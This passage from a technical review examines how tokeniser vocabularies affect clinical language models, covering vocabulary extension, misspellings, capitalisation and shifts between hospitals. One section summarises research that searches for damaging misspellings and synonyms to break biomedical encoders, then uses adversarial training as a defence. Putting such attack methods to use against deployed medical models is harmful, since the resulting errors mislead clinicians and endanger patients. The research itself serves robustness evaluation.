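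The X-ray results don't fit this explanation. The general vocabulary remained about 14 ROUGE-L points behind after pretraining, although the X-ray collection is several times larger than the other two and should have given the model the most practice with fragments. Part of the gap may come from the training set-up. Warr and colleagues chose batch sizes to fill the memory of one graphics processor, and the general tokeniser's longer inputs limited its batches to 32 reports. The limit on input length also differed between tokenisers. The experiment therefore kept the design, reports and starting weights the same, but the vocabulary size, input length and batch size varied.

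The savings in memory are easier to attribute. Warr and colleagues estimate the largest part of the memory needed for training, which holds the model's intermediate results, as:

memory ≈ 2BSV + 2BSD + N × (16BSD + 2BS²H)

B is the number of reports in a batch, S the number of tokens per report and V the size of the vocabulary. D is the length of each vector, N the number of layers and H the number of parallel attention calculations in each layer. In their models, D is 512, and N and H are both 8.

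For a 200-word report, about the average length of the CT findings, the formula gives about 22 million with one token per word and a vocabulary of 9,400. With 2.7 tokens per word, or 540 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives about 127 million, almost six times as much. Most of the increase comes from the longer input, since the formula gives 83 million for 540 tokens even with the small vocabulary.

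### Six words from kidney reports

A much smaller change to the vocabulary produced one of the largest reported effects. Yang, Sucholutsky and colleagues (*exKidneyBERT*, 2024) wanted to extract two facts from pathology reports on transplanted kidneys: whether the patient's body was rejecting the organ, and how severe the scarring was. They had 3,428 reports, totaling about 1.5 million words, from one Californian hospital.

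They continued pretraining Clinical BERT on these reports and called the result Kidney BERT. To make exKidneyBERT, they repeated the training with the same text and starting weights, but first added six terms to the vocabulary: "interstitial", "fibrosis", "tubular", "atrophy", "T-cell" and "antibody". The two models also had the same design, and their vocabularies of about 29,000 tokens differed by only those six entries, which makes them more closely matched than most models compared in this field.

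| Task | Clinical BERT | Kidney BERT | exKidneyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the statement on antibody-mediated rejection (% of words found) | 46.1 | 46.1 | 83.3 |
| Find the statement on T-cell-mediated rejection (% of words found) | 65.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| Find the grade of scarring (% exact matches) | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| Classify reports by rejection (F1) | 75.0 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Classify reports by grade of scarring (F1) | 72.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |

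Further training with the old vocabulary barely helped. Kidney BERT found only 46.1% of the words on antibody-mediated rejection, compared with 66.7% for BioBERT. Adding the six new tokens in exKidneyBERT raised Kidney BERT's figure to 83.3%. According to Yang and colleagues, the older models failed on the phrase "antibody-mediated", which their tokeniser splits into pieces such as "anti" and "body", while exKidneyBERT handled it correctly.

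The result is less general than it looks, because the researchers chose the six terms to suit the test. Four of them come from the question about scarring, and the other two occur in the answers to the question about rejection. The measure also divides the overlap by the length of the correct answer, so a model is not penalized for marking too much text. Plain BERT, BioBERT, Clinical BERT and Kidney BERT all scored 65.3% on T-cell-mediated rejection, which suggests that the score depends on a few recurring phrases. If so, learning to handle one phrase can change the average a lot.

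For the classification tasks, Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that contained the six terms. exKidneyBERT then scored lower on scarring, which they took as confirmation that its advantage came from its new tokens. But its score on rejection rose under the same conditions, even though the remaining text should have contained few uses of those tokens. Only about 230 reports showed either type of rejection, and a fifth of the data was used for testing, so both changes may be due to chance.

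### How to add tokens to an existing model

Yang and colleagues extended a vocabulary instead of building a new one, which avoids the cost of pretraining from scratch. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the new tokens, for example by building a tokeniser from medical text and taking its most frequent entries that the old vocabulary lacks.
2. Add a vector for each new token to the model's input table. A text-writing model also needs one in its output table, which it uses to score possible next tokens.
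3. Give each new vector its starting values.
4. Train the model further so that the new vectors and the old weights fit together.

Adding k tokens to a text-writing model with separate input and output tables adds 2 × k × d parameters, where d is the length of each token's vector. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where d is 4,096, 10,000 new tokens add about 82 million parameters, or 1% of the model. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, reduced this growth by first replacing entries that were of little use. These were tokens that the tokeniser can never produce, or that occur so rarely in the training text that their vectors are barely trained. They found 1,528 replaceable entries in Llama 3.1 and 3,987 in Qwen 2.5.

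The starting values matter because the rest of the model has learned to work with the old vectors. A random vector is meaningless to the layers above it, and a rare drug name may not occur often enough in the new training text to correct this. The model also loses what it had learned about the old pieces in combination. A common remedy is to average the vectors of the pieces that the new token replaces:

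new vector = (vector of piece 1 + … + vector of piece n) ÷ n

*Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025), which is about models for online shopping, uses this averaging method because earlier work had found it better than random values. But an average ignores the order of the pieces, and the average of "hyper" and "tension" may be far from the meaning of high blood pressure.

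### Ten thousand Korean terms

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A pre-trained BERT for Korean medical natural language processing*, compared two versions of a general Korean encoder after further pretraining on 116 million words from medical textbooks, research articles and health news. One version kept the old vocabulary of 16,424 tokens. The other added 10,562 medical terms, whose starting vectors were not derived from those of the old tokens. The text, the training method and the other starting weights were the same.

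| Model | Entity recognition (F1) | Sentence similarity (correlation with human ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| General Korean encoder | 84.7 | 0.823 |
| Medical training, old vocabulary | 86.6 | 0.869 |
| Medical training, extended vocabulary | 84.7 | 0.851 |

The new tokens cancelled the whole benefit of medical training for entity recognition and more than a third of it for sentence similarity. Kim and colleagues suspect that the tokens' starting vectors caused the loss. The number of terms probably contributed too, since the model in the Korean experiment had to learn over 10,000 new vectors, many of them for much rarer words than the six that a model had to learn for the kidney reports, which use those words constantly.

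### Word pieces from a medical dictionary

Hasan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models*, tried to add medical pieces without further pretraining. Drugs in the same class often have names with the same ending. Atenolol and timolol, for example, are beta blockers, which slow the heart, and both names end in "olol". BERT's tokeniser splits them into ate-no-lo-l and t-imo-lo-l, so neither name keeps "olol" as a single piece.

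The team's K-Tokeniser takes frequent pieces from the drug and disease names in the Unified Medical Language System, or from hospital notes. It splits every word with three tokenisers: BERT's own, a version with added drug pieces, and a version with added disease pieces. It then picks a split using a score based on how frequent the pieces are in medical names. This score usually favours the split with the fewest pieces. The vectors for new pieces start as averages of the old ones, and the only training is fine-tuning on the task.

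Hasan and colleagues compared ClinicalBERT with and without the K-Tokeniser on hospital notes. They also added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Clinical concepts (F1) | Relations between drugs and other details (F1) | Diagnosis and procedure codes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, old vocabulary | 91.4 | 94.6 | 53.0 |
| New pieces, random starting vectors | 90.8 | 94.6 | 53.1 |
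| New pieces, averaged starting vectors | 90.5 | 94.6 | 52.6 |
| Averaged vectors and choice between splits | 91.7 | 94.9 | 66.9 |

Averaging did no better than random values here, and adding new pieces alone slightly lowered the score for clinical concepts. Scores improved only once the program chose between splits, and the gains were small except in coding (assigning standard codes to a patient's diagnoses and procedures). Drug names seemed the most likely to benefit, but their F1 hardly changed, going from 95.5 to 95.4 with pieces from the medical dictionary and to 95.7 with pieces from hospital notes.

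The large gain in coding is hard to attribute to the new pieces. The K-Tokeniser has a setting that makes it return to BERT's splits when the new ones shorten a sentence by more than a given proportion. With the proportion set to zero, it should do so for every sentence that the new pieces shorten. The coding score at that setting was still 66.4, compared with 66.9 when the K-Tokeniser never returned to BERT's splits. If the K-Tokeniser works as Hasan and colleagues describe, most of the gain remains without most of the new splits. The gain may look large because ClinicalBERT's score was too low. On the full set of codes, ClinicalBERT scored 41.8, while the K-Tokeniser version scored 57.6 and other published systems scored 58 to 60.

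### Tying new tokens to the old split

*AVocaDo* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2021) adds tokens during fine-tuning, taking them from the task's own training text. It adds them in batches, most frequent first, until the average number of tokens per word falls to a chosen threshold. For ChemProt, a collection of sentences about chemicals and proteins, it added about 1,600 tokens.

Because such datasets are small, the new vectors can easily overfit. Hong and colleagues counter this by passing each sentence through the model twice, once split with the old vocabulary and once with the new. They add a term to the training objective that favors similar vectors for the two versions of a sentence and different vectors for different sentences. The model already handles the old split well, so the vectors it produces from that split guide the training of the new tokens.

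The full method raised BERT's F1 on ChemProt from 79.4 to 81.1. With the new tokens but without the anchor, F1 was 78.5, lower than with the original vocabulary. The full method also added 0.6 points to SciBERT and 0.8 to BioBERT, which already had scientific or biomedical training. Each comparison used the same starting weights and training data but a different training objective. Hong and colleagues did not test a similar extra objective with the old vocabulary, so some of the gain could come from processing every sentence twice.

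Larger models still need an anchor or further training. In *From Token to Token Pair*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced about 5,000 rare tokens in text-generating models with frequent medical combinations, keeping the vocabulary size constant. They then trained only the new vectors, using the original model's answers as the target. On the task of identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had an F1 of 20.1 with the old tokens and 21.8 with the new ones after this training. With averaged starting vectors and no training, its F1 fell to 6.4.

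Starting from vectors the model itself has computed, as Kaplan and colleagues did, may reduce the training needed, but neither the Korean model nor the K-Tokeniser used that method.

### Where a new vocabulary helps most

The amount of pretraining seems to matter most. In the radiology experiment, the general vocabulary did worst when the model had learned only from the reports, and pretraining removed much of its disadvantage on two collections. Balde and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. They continued training Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 100 million tokens of medical text, with and without 10,000 medical tokens added to their vocabularies. When the models summarised a random selection of clinical case reports, the new tokens barely raised ROUGE-L, from 24.9 to 25.0 for Llama and from 24.7 to 25.0 for Qwen. But with the new tokens,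 Llama reached its best version after 3,500 training steps instead of 7,500, and Qwen after 3,500 instead of 8,000.

Shorter inputs explain only a small part of this saving, since the new tokens shortened typical reports by less than a tenth. The models evidently learned faster from whole words but ended at about the same level. The summaries may still have differed in ways that ROUGE-L does not measure. On a scale of 1 to 5, another language model rated the coherence of the Llama summaries at 3.3 with the new tokens and 2.7 without them, but it rated only 100 medical samples in total.

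The effect of a vocabulary entry also seems to shrink as models grow. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect without training a second model. A byte-pair tokeniser ranks candidate tokens in the order it would add them, and the vocabulary stops at an arbitrary point, such as the 32,000th. Strings just before and just after that point are about equally common, so a jump in the model's predictions there must come from whether a string has an entry. In text-writing models with fewer than 100 million parameters, an entry made the model assign up to 17 times as much probability to the string, compared with about 2.7 times at 850 million parameters. These are probabilities for general text, and a higher probability need not mean a more accurate answer.

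A new vocabulary is also more likely to help in a narrow specialty, because a few technical terms make up a large share of the text. In *Vocabulary Modifications for Domain-adaptive Pretraining of Clinical Language Models*, Lamproudis, Henriksson and Dalianis (2022) continued pretraining a general Swedish encoder on clinical text. They got better results on two clinical tasks with a clinical vocabulary than with the general one. New tokens can make results worse when the old tokeniser seldom splits words. Balde and colleagues repeated their experiment with Indian court judgments, for which Qwen's tokeniser already averaged about 1.1 tokens per word. Adding legal tokens lowered Qwen's ROUGE-L by about 1.5 points.

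Shortening long inputs is the most dependable reason to change the vocabulary, because it helps even if the model understands words no better. The record of a single intensive care stay can exceed 64,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues' medical tokens shortened such records by 23% to 32% and cut processing time by 34% to 63%. Accuracy held steady or rose, although all the models were already poor at these tasks. With Llama 3, some of the apparent improvement in predicting deaths came from formatting, as the share of answers in the required format rose from 33% to 89%.

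### An experiment that would separate the causes

PubMedBERT's ablation changed the vocabulary and the starting weights together, and its gain came mainly from a task with truncated inputs. Separating these influences would take four encoders of the same design:

| | Random weights, then medical text | General text first, then medical text |
|---|---|---|
| General vocabulary | A | B |
| Medical vocabulary | C | D |

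Comparing C with A would measure the effect of the vocabulary when training starts from random weights, and comparing D with B would measure it after general pretraining. If the two differences were equal, the effect would not depend on the starting point. Comparing A with B, and C with D, would measure what general pretraining contributes under each vocabulary.

Both vocabularies should have the same number of tokens, so that the models are the same size. Tokens that occur in both should also start with the same vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) matched starting vectors in this way for 14 general text-writing models that differ only in their tokeniser. It trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, because the length of training strongly affects performance. A byte-level model therefore learned from about 100 gigabytes of text, and a model with Gemma 2's tokeniser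 from 471 gigabytes. For a medical comparison, equal amounts of text would be fairer to the general vocabulary, and a second run with equal numbers of tokens would show how much this choice matters.

To isolate the effect of input length, the researchers would test each encoder on two sets of hospital notes. The first would contain only notes that fit within the usual 512 tokens under either vocabulary, so any difference would have to come from how the models represent words. The second would contain longer notes, cut off at that limit. If the medical vocabulary had a larger advantage on the longer notes, the increase would come from fitting in more of each note.

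Counting tokens per word can't replace this experiment. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared 159 models in nine languages. Average scores differed by 4.5 points among the 14 models from TokSuite, so the tokeniser clearly matters. But no measure they tested, including fertility (the number of tokens per word), consistently predicted which tokeniser would produce the better model.

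The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing. With three runs of each encoder, to measure chance variation, and two rounds of pretraining for B and D, training them all would take about 90 days on the equipment that trained PubMedBERT in five days. The test sets should contain thousands of labelled names, so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of answers.

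## Misspellings, grammatical errors and irregular capitals in clinical notes

Staff write hospital notes under time pressure, often in fragments and without a spelling checker. A misspelt word is usually not in any vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it in an unfamiliar way. If bad splits are the main reason clinical models fail on such notes, misspellings should do much more harm than errors that leave every word correctly spelt, such as a wrong verb form.

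### How many errors notes contain

Published rates of misspelling in clinical notes vary widely. Dalianis (2018), in *Characteristics of Patient Records and Clinical Corpora*, collects figures of 2.3% of words in Australian notes, about 10% in French notes, and 1.1% and 7.6% in two sets of Swedish records. The rate is at most 0.44% in newspapers and about 0.8% in web text.

Some of this variation comes from how researchers count errors. The Swedish figure of 7.6% is from Uddin and Dalianis, whose program looked up each word in a general dictionary, a medical dictionary and a list of abbreviations. The program first gave a rate of 12%, which fell to 7.6% when they removed correct words it had marked as errors.

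The variety of misspellings also differs between kinds of note. In *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*, Workman, Shao and colleagues (2019) searched the records of US veterans for misspellings of the most frequent words. They found 211 different misspellings in about 27,000 emergency notes but only 48 in 50,000 pathology reports. The emergency notes included eight different misspellings of "presents". In both collections, about half of the misspellings were missing a letter.

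Dictated notes have a different kind of error. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes with the original recordings. The software made 7.4 errors per 100 words. A professional transcriptionist reduced this to 0.4, and the notes that doctors signed had 0.3. Most of the software's errors were missing, added or wrong words, not misspellings. It changed "Rapamune", a drug that prevents organ rejection, to "verapamil", a heart drug, and a 17-year-old patient to a 70-year-old. A tokeniser handles the wrong drug name as it would in any other note, so a better vocabulary can't help with such errors.

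Some hospitals now use AI programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The errors in these drafts also tend to concern content. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and invented content in 11.5%.

### How one wrong letter changes a split

BERT's vocabulary has an entry for "insulin". If someone types "insulinn", the longest match is still "insulin", and the tokeniser produces insulin-n. An error in the first letter does more damage. Someone who hits U instead of the neighbouring I types "unsulin", and the tokeniser can't use the entry for "insulin". If the longest entries that fit are "un", "sul" and "in", the model receives three vectors that it learned from other words.

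A medical vocabulary doesn't prevent misspellings from causing problems. PubMedBERT's vocabulary has an entry for "naloxone", but probably none for "naloxine", so the model would lose the vector it learned for the drug's name. The misspelling may therefore do more harm than it does with BERT's vocabulary, which has no entry for "naloxone" and splits both spellings into pieces that begin with na-lo.

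### Sixteen kinds of change

In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) measured how much small errors lower the scores of three clinical models trained on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III. ClinicalBERT (the version that started from BioBERT) and ClinicalXLNet use word pieces, while ClinicalELMo builds its word vectors from characters.

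The researchers used four tasks:

- finding descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes in abstracts of clinical trials
- identifying relations between medical problems, tests and treatments in patient reports
- deciding whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MedNLI)
- rating how similar two clinical sentences are

They wrote programs that make seven kinds of change to letters and nine to words. The letter-level programs delete, insert, repeat, replace or swap letters, change capitals, or replace words with misspellings from a Wikipedia list of common misspellings. The word-level programs abbreviate phrases, expand abbreviations, delete words, repeat them, reorder them, replace them with synonyms, add or remove a negation, use singular verbs for plural ones or the reverse, or change verb tenses.

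In the main test, each example had at most one change, which is a realistic amount of error. According to the counts in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes* (Paik and von der Wense, 2025), a MedNLI test example averages about 38 tokens, so one altered word is roughly 3% of the text.

ClinicalBERT's accuracy on the unaltered MedNLI test was 82.35%. The table shows what twelve of the changes did to it.

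| Change | Example | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misspelling | pacemaker → pacemkaer | 73.92 | 8.43 |
| Capitals changed | nasal → NASAL | 75.17 | 7.18 |
| Phrase abbreviated | shortness of breath → SOB | 75.19 | 7.16 |
| Letter repeated | abdominal → abdomminal | 76.11 | 6.24 |
| Letters swapped | found → fuond | 76.40 | 5.95 |
| Verb in the wrong number | the patient has → the patient have | 76.47 | 5.88 |
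| Letter deleted | seizure → sezure | 76.79 | 5.56 |
| Letter inserted | patient → pataient | 76.80 | 5.55 |
| Letter replaced | metastasis → metastasos | 77.05 | 5.30 |
| Verb tense changed | revealed → reveals | 77.25 | 5.10 |
| Abbreviation expanded | GI → gastrointestinal | 77.62 | 4.73 |
| Word repeated | seizure → seizure seizure | 78.96 | 3.39 |

Verbs in the wrong number lowered accuracy about as much as swapped letters did, even though they leave medical terms intact. Bad splitting of medical terms by the tokeniser therefore can't be the whole explanation. The results for abbreviations also suggest this. Writing "SOB" for "shortness of breath" usually makes the input shorter, while expanding "GI" to "gastrointestinal" adds a long medical word. If splitting were the main problem, expansion should have done more harm than abbreviation, but it did less. An abbreviation can be hard to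 interpret however the tokeniser splits it. Dalianis cites a count of more than 20 meanings for "RA", including rheumatoid arthritis, renal artery and right atrium.

Misspellings of ordinary words can also cause errors. ClinicalBERT correctly found a contradiction between a note that recorded no remaining symptoms and a statement that the patient had severe abdominal pain. When the program changed "symptoms" to "symtpoms" and "severe" to "seveer", the model no longer found the contradiction. A general vocabulary handles both words well when they are spelt correctly.

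Additional errors lowered ClinicalBERT's MedNLI score less than the first did. The model lost an average of 6.3 points with one letter-level change per example and 12.2 points with up to four.

### Do word-level changes really do more harm?

One letter-level change lowered scores by an average of 6.1 points across the three models and four tasks, and one word-level change lowered them by 7.1. Moradi and colleagues concluded that the models are more sensitive to errors in words than in letters. But some of their word-level changes alter a sentence's meaning, which may also change the correct answer.

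They checked the labels for four of the sixteen kinds of change: deleted words, reordered words, synonyms and negation. For each of these, they collected 200 examples per dataset, corrected wrong labels and discarded text that no longer made sense. They did not check the labels for the other twelve kinds, which are in the table above.

To test whether this was safe, they asked ten people with medical training to judge 50 altered examples. Thirty came from the unchecked kinds. By majority vote, 26 of these kept their meaning and one did not, with tied votes on the other three. Of the 20 examples from the checked kinds, only 6 kept their meaning and 8 were no longer understandable. Most of the unchecked labels are therefore probably right, but one changed meaning in 30 is about 3%, and wrong labels at that rate could produce up to half of a 6-point drop.

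The published averages let us separate the word-level changes that usually preserve meaning from the four that often don't. The table shows the average drop on MedNLI, in points.

| Kind of change | ClinicalBERT | ClinicalXLNet | ClinicalELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven letter-level changes | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Five word-level changes that usually keep the meaning | 5.3 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Four word-level changes that often alter it | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.7 |

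The extra harm from word-level changes comes from the four that often alter the meaning. A model that misses an added "not" has failed to understand the sentence, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to typing errors. Without those four, letter-level changes did slightly more harm than word-level ones to the two models that use word pieces, and about the same harm to ClinicalELMo. This is consistent with broken words adding about a point to the harm from a general sensitivity to unusual text. But when ClinicalXLNet identified relations, the word-level changes that keep the meaning did slightly more harm than the letter-level ones.

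ClinicalELMo, which does not use word pieces, provides another rough estimate of how much they contribute to the drop in scores. Letter-level changes lowered its scores by 5.0 points on average over the four tasks, compared with 6.3 for ClinicalBERT and 6.9 for ClinicalXLNet. If word pieces explained the whole difference, they would account for about a fifth of ClinicalBERT's drop and a little over a quarter of ClinicalXLNet's. The true share could be larger or smaller, because the three models differ in many other ways and ClinicalELMo also had the lowest scores on unaltered text.

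### Errors chosen to do the most damage

Random errors often fall on words that don't affect the model's answer. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) searched for errors that affect it. One of their programs removes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence depends on it. The program then tries misspellings or synonyms of the most important words and keeps those that do the most harm. They attacked four encoders on five tasks, two with clinical text and three with research abstracts.

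Scores fell by an average of 21.0 points with altered letters and 18.9 with replaced words. Moradi and Samwald suggested that letter changes did more harm this time because misspellings produce word pieces that hardly ever appeared in the training data. But their programs were also less restricted when changing letters. A replacement word had to pass automatic tests, such as having a similar vector or being the same part of speech, while a misspelling did not have to resemble another real word.

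These automatic tests miss some changes in meaning. In one published example, "acute STEMI", a type of heart attack, became "severe STEMI". Moradi and Samwald treat the two as equivalent, but in medicine "acute" means sudden or recent, not severe. The drops in performance come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't estimate how well a model would do on ordinary notes.

Altering letters lowered SciBERT's score by 21.0 points and BioBERT's by 20.9. SciBERT's scientific vocabulary contains more whole medical words than the general BERT vocabulary that BioBERT uses, but it did not protect the model against misspellings of those words.

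Training text did make some difference. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT (again the version based on BioBERT, with the same vocabulary) were each more stable on the kind of text they had learned from most recently. On MedNLI, altered letters lowered BioBERT's score by an average of 19.6 points and ClinicalBERT's by only 17.0. On questions about research abstracts, BioBERT lost 18.9 points and ClinicalBERT lost 21.8.

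### Irregular capitals

Changing capitals is a cleaner test of splitting, because it leaves the spelling, grammar and word order the same. A tokeniser that distinguishes capitals treats "patient", "Patient" and "PATIENT" as three different strings, and its vocabulary may include one but not another. Hospital notes often use capitals irregularly, which makes such a tokeniser split more words.

Paik and von der Wense compared BERT's two vocabularies, with and without capitals. The lower-case version produced 11.4% fewer tokens on the notes in MIMIC-III, but only 4.1% fewer on ordinary web text. It also reduced the number of MIMIC-III sentences longer than 128 tokens by 36%, so a model with that limit would cut off fewer sentences.

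They then trained both versions of BERT further on MIMIC-III. They also trained a third version, which uses the lower-case vocabulary but adds a separate vector for capitals:

input vector = token vector + position vector + segment vector + case vector

The segment vector marks which of two texts a token belongs to. The case vector has four possible values: lower case, all capitals, initial capital and mixed case. "PNEUMONIA" and "pneumonia" therefore have the same token vectors, and the model can learn to use or ignore the difference in case.

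The table shows results after the longer of two training periods. The last two columns show how much each model's MedNLI score fell when the researchers converted the whole development set to lower case or to capitals.

| Version | MedNLI accuracy (%) | Clinical concepts (F1) | Identifying details, 2014 test (F1) | Loss in lower case (points) | Loss in capitals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
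| Capitals kept | 81.3 | 87.8 | 92.9 | 0.4 | 21.5 |
| Lower case | 83.3 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower case with case vector | 82.8 | 88.2 | 93.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On ordinary notes, the version of BERT that ignores capitals did slightly better than the one that keeps them, even at finding names and other identifying details, where one might expect capitals to be useful. The differences are too small to credit to capitals alone, because the two versions also started from different weights.

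Text entirely in capitals had a much larger effect. The model that kept capitals lost 21.5 points, although the meaning was unchanged. Few hospitals write whole notes in capitals, but the result shows that splitting words in unfamiliar ways can do serious harm by itself. It also helps explain why changing the capitalization of a single word lowered ClinicalBERT's score by 7 points in the study by Moradi and colleagues. Most letters in a note are lower case, so most of those changes must have added capitals.

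Further training on hospital notes made BERT better at handling text in capitals, without any change to its vocabulary. Before this training, the version of BERT that preserves capitals scored 38.1 points lower on MedNLI when the text was in capitals. The loss fell to 33.9 points after the shorter period of training and to 21.5 after the longer one. In finding clinical concepts, the loss fell from 37.8 points to 16.4. This supports the view that a model can learn to handle awkward word splits if they occur often enough in its training text, though a large loss remained even after the longer training.

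### The same diagnosis in other words

Even without errors, doctors describe the same diagnosis in different words. Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*, tested 19 models on such rewordings. They took 100 descriptions from the list of diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing and had ChatGPT rephrase each ten times. For example, "Traumatic amputation of shoulder and upper arm" became "Shoulder and upper arm amputated due to trauma".

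Each model turned the official and rephrased descriptions into vectors. A rephrased description counted as correctly matched if the nearest official vector was that of the original. The best general model, from Jina, matched 84.0%. The best clinical model, one of several called ClinicalBERT, matched 64.4%. Excoffier and colleagues concluded that specialised models are more sensitive to small changes, perhaps because their training text is too narrow.

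A difference in training explains the gap better. The most successful models had all been given extra training to produce similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings, and none of the clinical models had. PubMedBERT matched only 48.9%, but a version with the same vocabulary and this extra training, on a large general dataset, matched 78.1%.

| Group | Number of models | Correct matches (%) |
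|---|---|---|
| With sentence training | 6 | 74.6 to 84.0 |
| Clinical or biomedical, without it | 9 | 38.2 to 64.4 |
| General, without it | 4 | 31.5 to 52.1 |

Among models without sentence training, the clinical and biomedical ones averaged 48.9% and the general ones 42.1%, so medical training, if anything, helped. The results also give little evidence that vocabulary is decisive. Plain BERT, with its general vocabulary, matched 52.1%, slightly more than PubMedBERT, which has a medical vocabulary. With sentence training, PubMedBERT outperformed two of the general models and did worse than the other three.

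### Lower-casing, training on errors and correcting them

Converting text to lower case is the easiest remedy, and for some tasks it works even with a model trained to distinguish capitals. In tests by Paik and von der Wense, the version of BERT that keeps capitals lost only 0.4 points on MedNLI and 1.7 in finding clinical concepts when given lower-case text, but it lost 10.6 and 13.7 points on two tests of finding names and other identifying details. A hospital that removes such details before sharing its notes would need a model trained on lower-case text, or one with a case vector.

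Including errors in the training data can help with misspellings, which lower-casing does not fix. It helped both BERT and CharacterBERT in the experiment by El Boukkouri and colleagues. Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned their four encoders again on a mixture of original and attacked examples, in three versions, with altered letters, replaced words or both. Scores on attacked text rose by 11.3 points on average. The largest gain, 13.2 points, came from training on both kinds of change.

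This training raised ClinicalBERT's accuracy on attacked MedNLI text from about 70% to 80.9%, still below the 86.5% that the original model reached on clean text. The trained model's accuracy on clean text was also higher, at 90.8%. Across all the models and tasks, the average gain on clean text was 2.4 points. But the same attack programs produced the errors for both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would handle kinds of error absent from their training.

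The alternative is to correct the text before the model receives it. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition*, built a corrector that looks up similarly spelt words in a list of 2.4 million words from PubMed abstracts. It ranks them by a weighted sum:

final score = λ × frequency score + (1 − λ) × context score

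The frequency score depends on how common a word is in the abstracts. The context score comes from a BERT-type model that predicts which word fits the sentence, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores. Correction raised F1 by about 2% for finding disease names in research abstracts and by about 25% for finding details in Korean lung cancer records. But the researchers had inserted the misspellings at random, so these gains don't show how much correction would improve the records as doctors wrote them.

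A corrector can also introduce errors. The program by Workman and colleagues, which dealt only with very frequent words, was right about 90% of the time when it flagged a misspelling and suggested a correction. In 12 of its 29 mistakes, it would have replaced a correctly spelt word with a different one. Rare drug names are at particular risk because a corrector that favours frequent words may change them into more common names. A dictionary also misses misspellings that are real words. Dalianis cites a Swedish note in which one wrong letter changed "inget förtroende" (no confidence) to "inger förtroende" (inspires confidence).

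Large language models can correct text without a fixed dictionary. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, used one such model, Mixtral, on Australian care-home notes in which about 8% of words had errors. It identified the errors correctly in 63% of a sample of notes. In another 17%, it got a single word wrong because of medical terminology.

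Sarwar and colleagues also tested whether correcting the errors was worth the effort. Leaving them in caused no major loss when the notes were used to predict depression and falls. They then added errors to MIMIC-III notes and used these to predict deaths. Performance declined significantly only when more than 10% of words had errors. The true error rates were somewhat higher, because Sarwar and colleagues treated the original notes as free of errors. *Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of English and Dutch Clinical Free-Text* (2017) had already found 357 different misspellings in MIMIC-III.

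Large differences between the tasks may explain why this tolerance seems at odds with the losses that Moradi and colleagues measured after a single change. A patient's record may mention a serious illness many times, so a prediction can still be correct despite a few misspellings, whereas one word can decide the answer in a MedNLI example. Correcting errors, or training on them, is therefore likely to matter most when a model has to extract a particular fact, such as a drug's name, from a short passage.

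## Clinical encoders in new hospitals and new kinds of document

Clinicians write differently across hospitals and specialties, so even an error-free note can be unfamiliar to a model. An encoder that does well on notes from the hospital that supplied its training text may do worse elsewhere. Its vocabulary could be the cause, if it splits the new hospital's terms into pieces that rarely appeared together in its training text. Or the training text may have been too narrow for the model to learn other ways of writing. A new vocabulary would fix only the first problem, and training on more varied or local text would fix only the second.

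### How notes differ

A standard German list of clinical documents includes more than 400 types, according to *Clinical document corpora*, a survey of text collections for medical research. Documents from cancer care, cardiology and radiology differ in their terms and structure.

Hospitals also arrange the same information differently. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports that doctors at the university hospital in Bern often group a stroke patient's other illnesses in a section on risk factors instead of listing each as a separate diagnosis. A model trained on such notes may rely on that grouping.

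Abbreviations vary by specialty. Eye doctors write OD, OS and OU for the right eye, the left eye and both eyes. *An Eye on Clinical BERT* (Harrigian, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an eye clinic in which "MI" means Michigan, where the patient is going on vacation, rather than myocardial infarction. As with other ambiguous abbreviations, a better vocabulary would not help the model tell the two meanings apart.

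De-identification, or removing names before sharing notes, adds another difference, since MIMIC-III has markers where a working hospital's notes have real names.

### Why so many models learned from one hospital

MIMIC-III covers 38,597 patients who were in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital. Researchers elsewhere can obtain these records, but privacy rules prevent the release of most hospital notes. Harrigian and colleagues, for example, could not release their labelled notes or trained models.

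Many test sets come from the same source. The sentences in MedNLI, for example, are from MIMIC-III, so a high score on it may reflect familiarity with one hospital's notes rather than an ability to handle clinical text in general.

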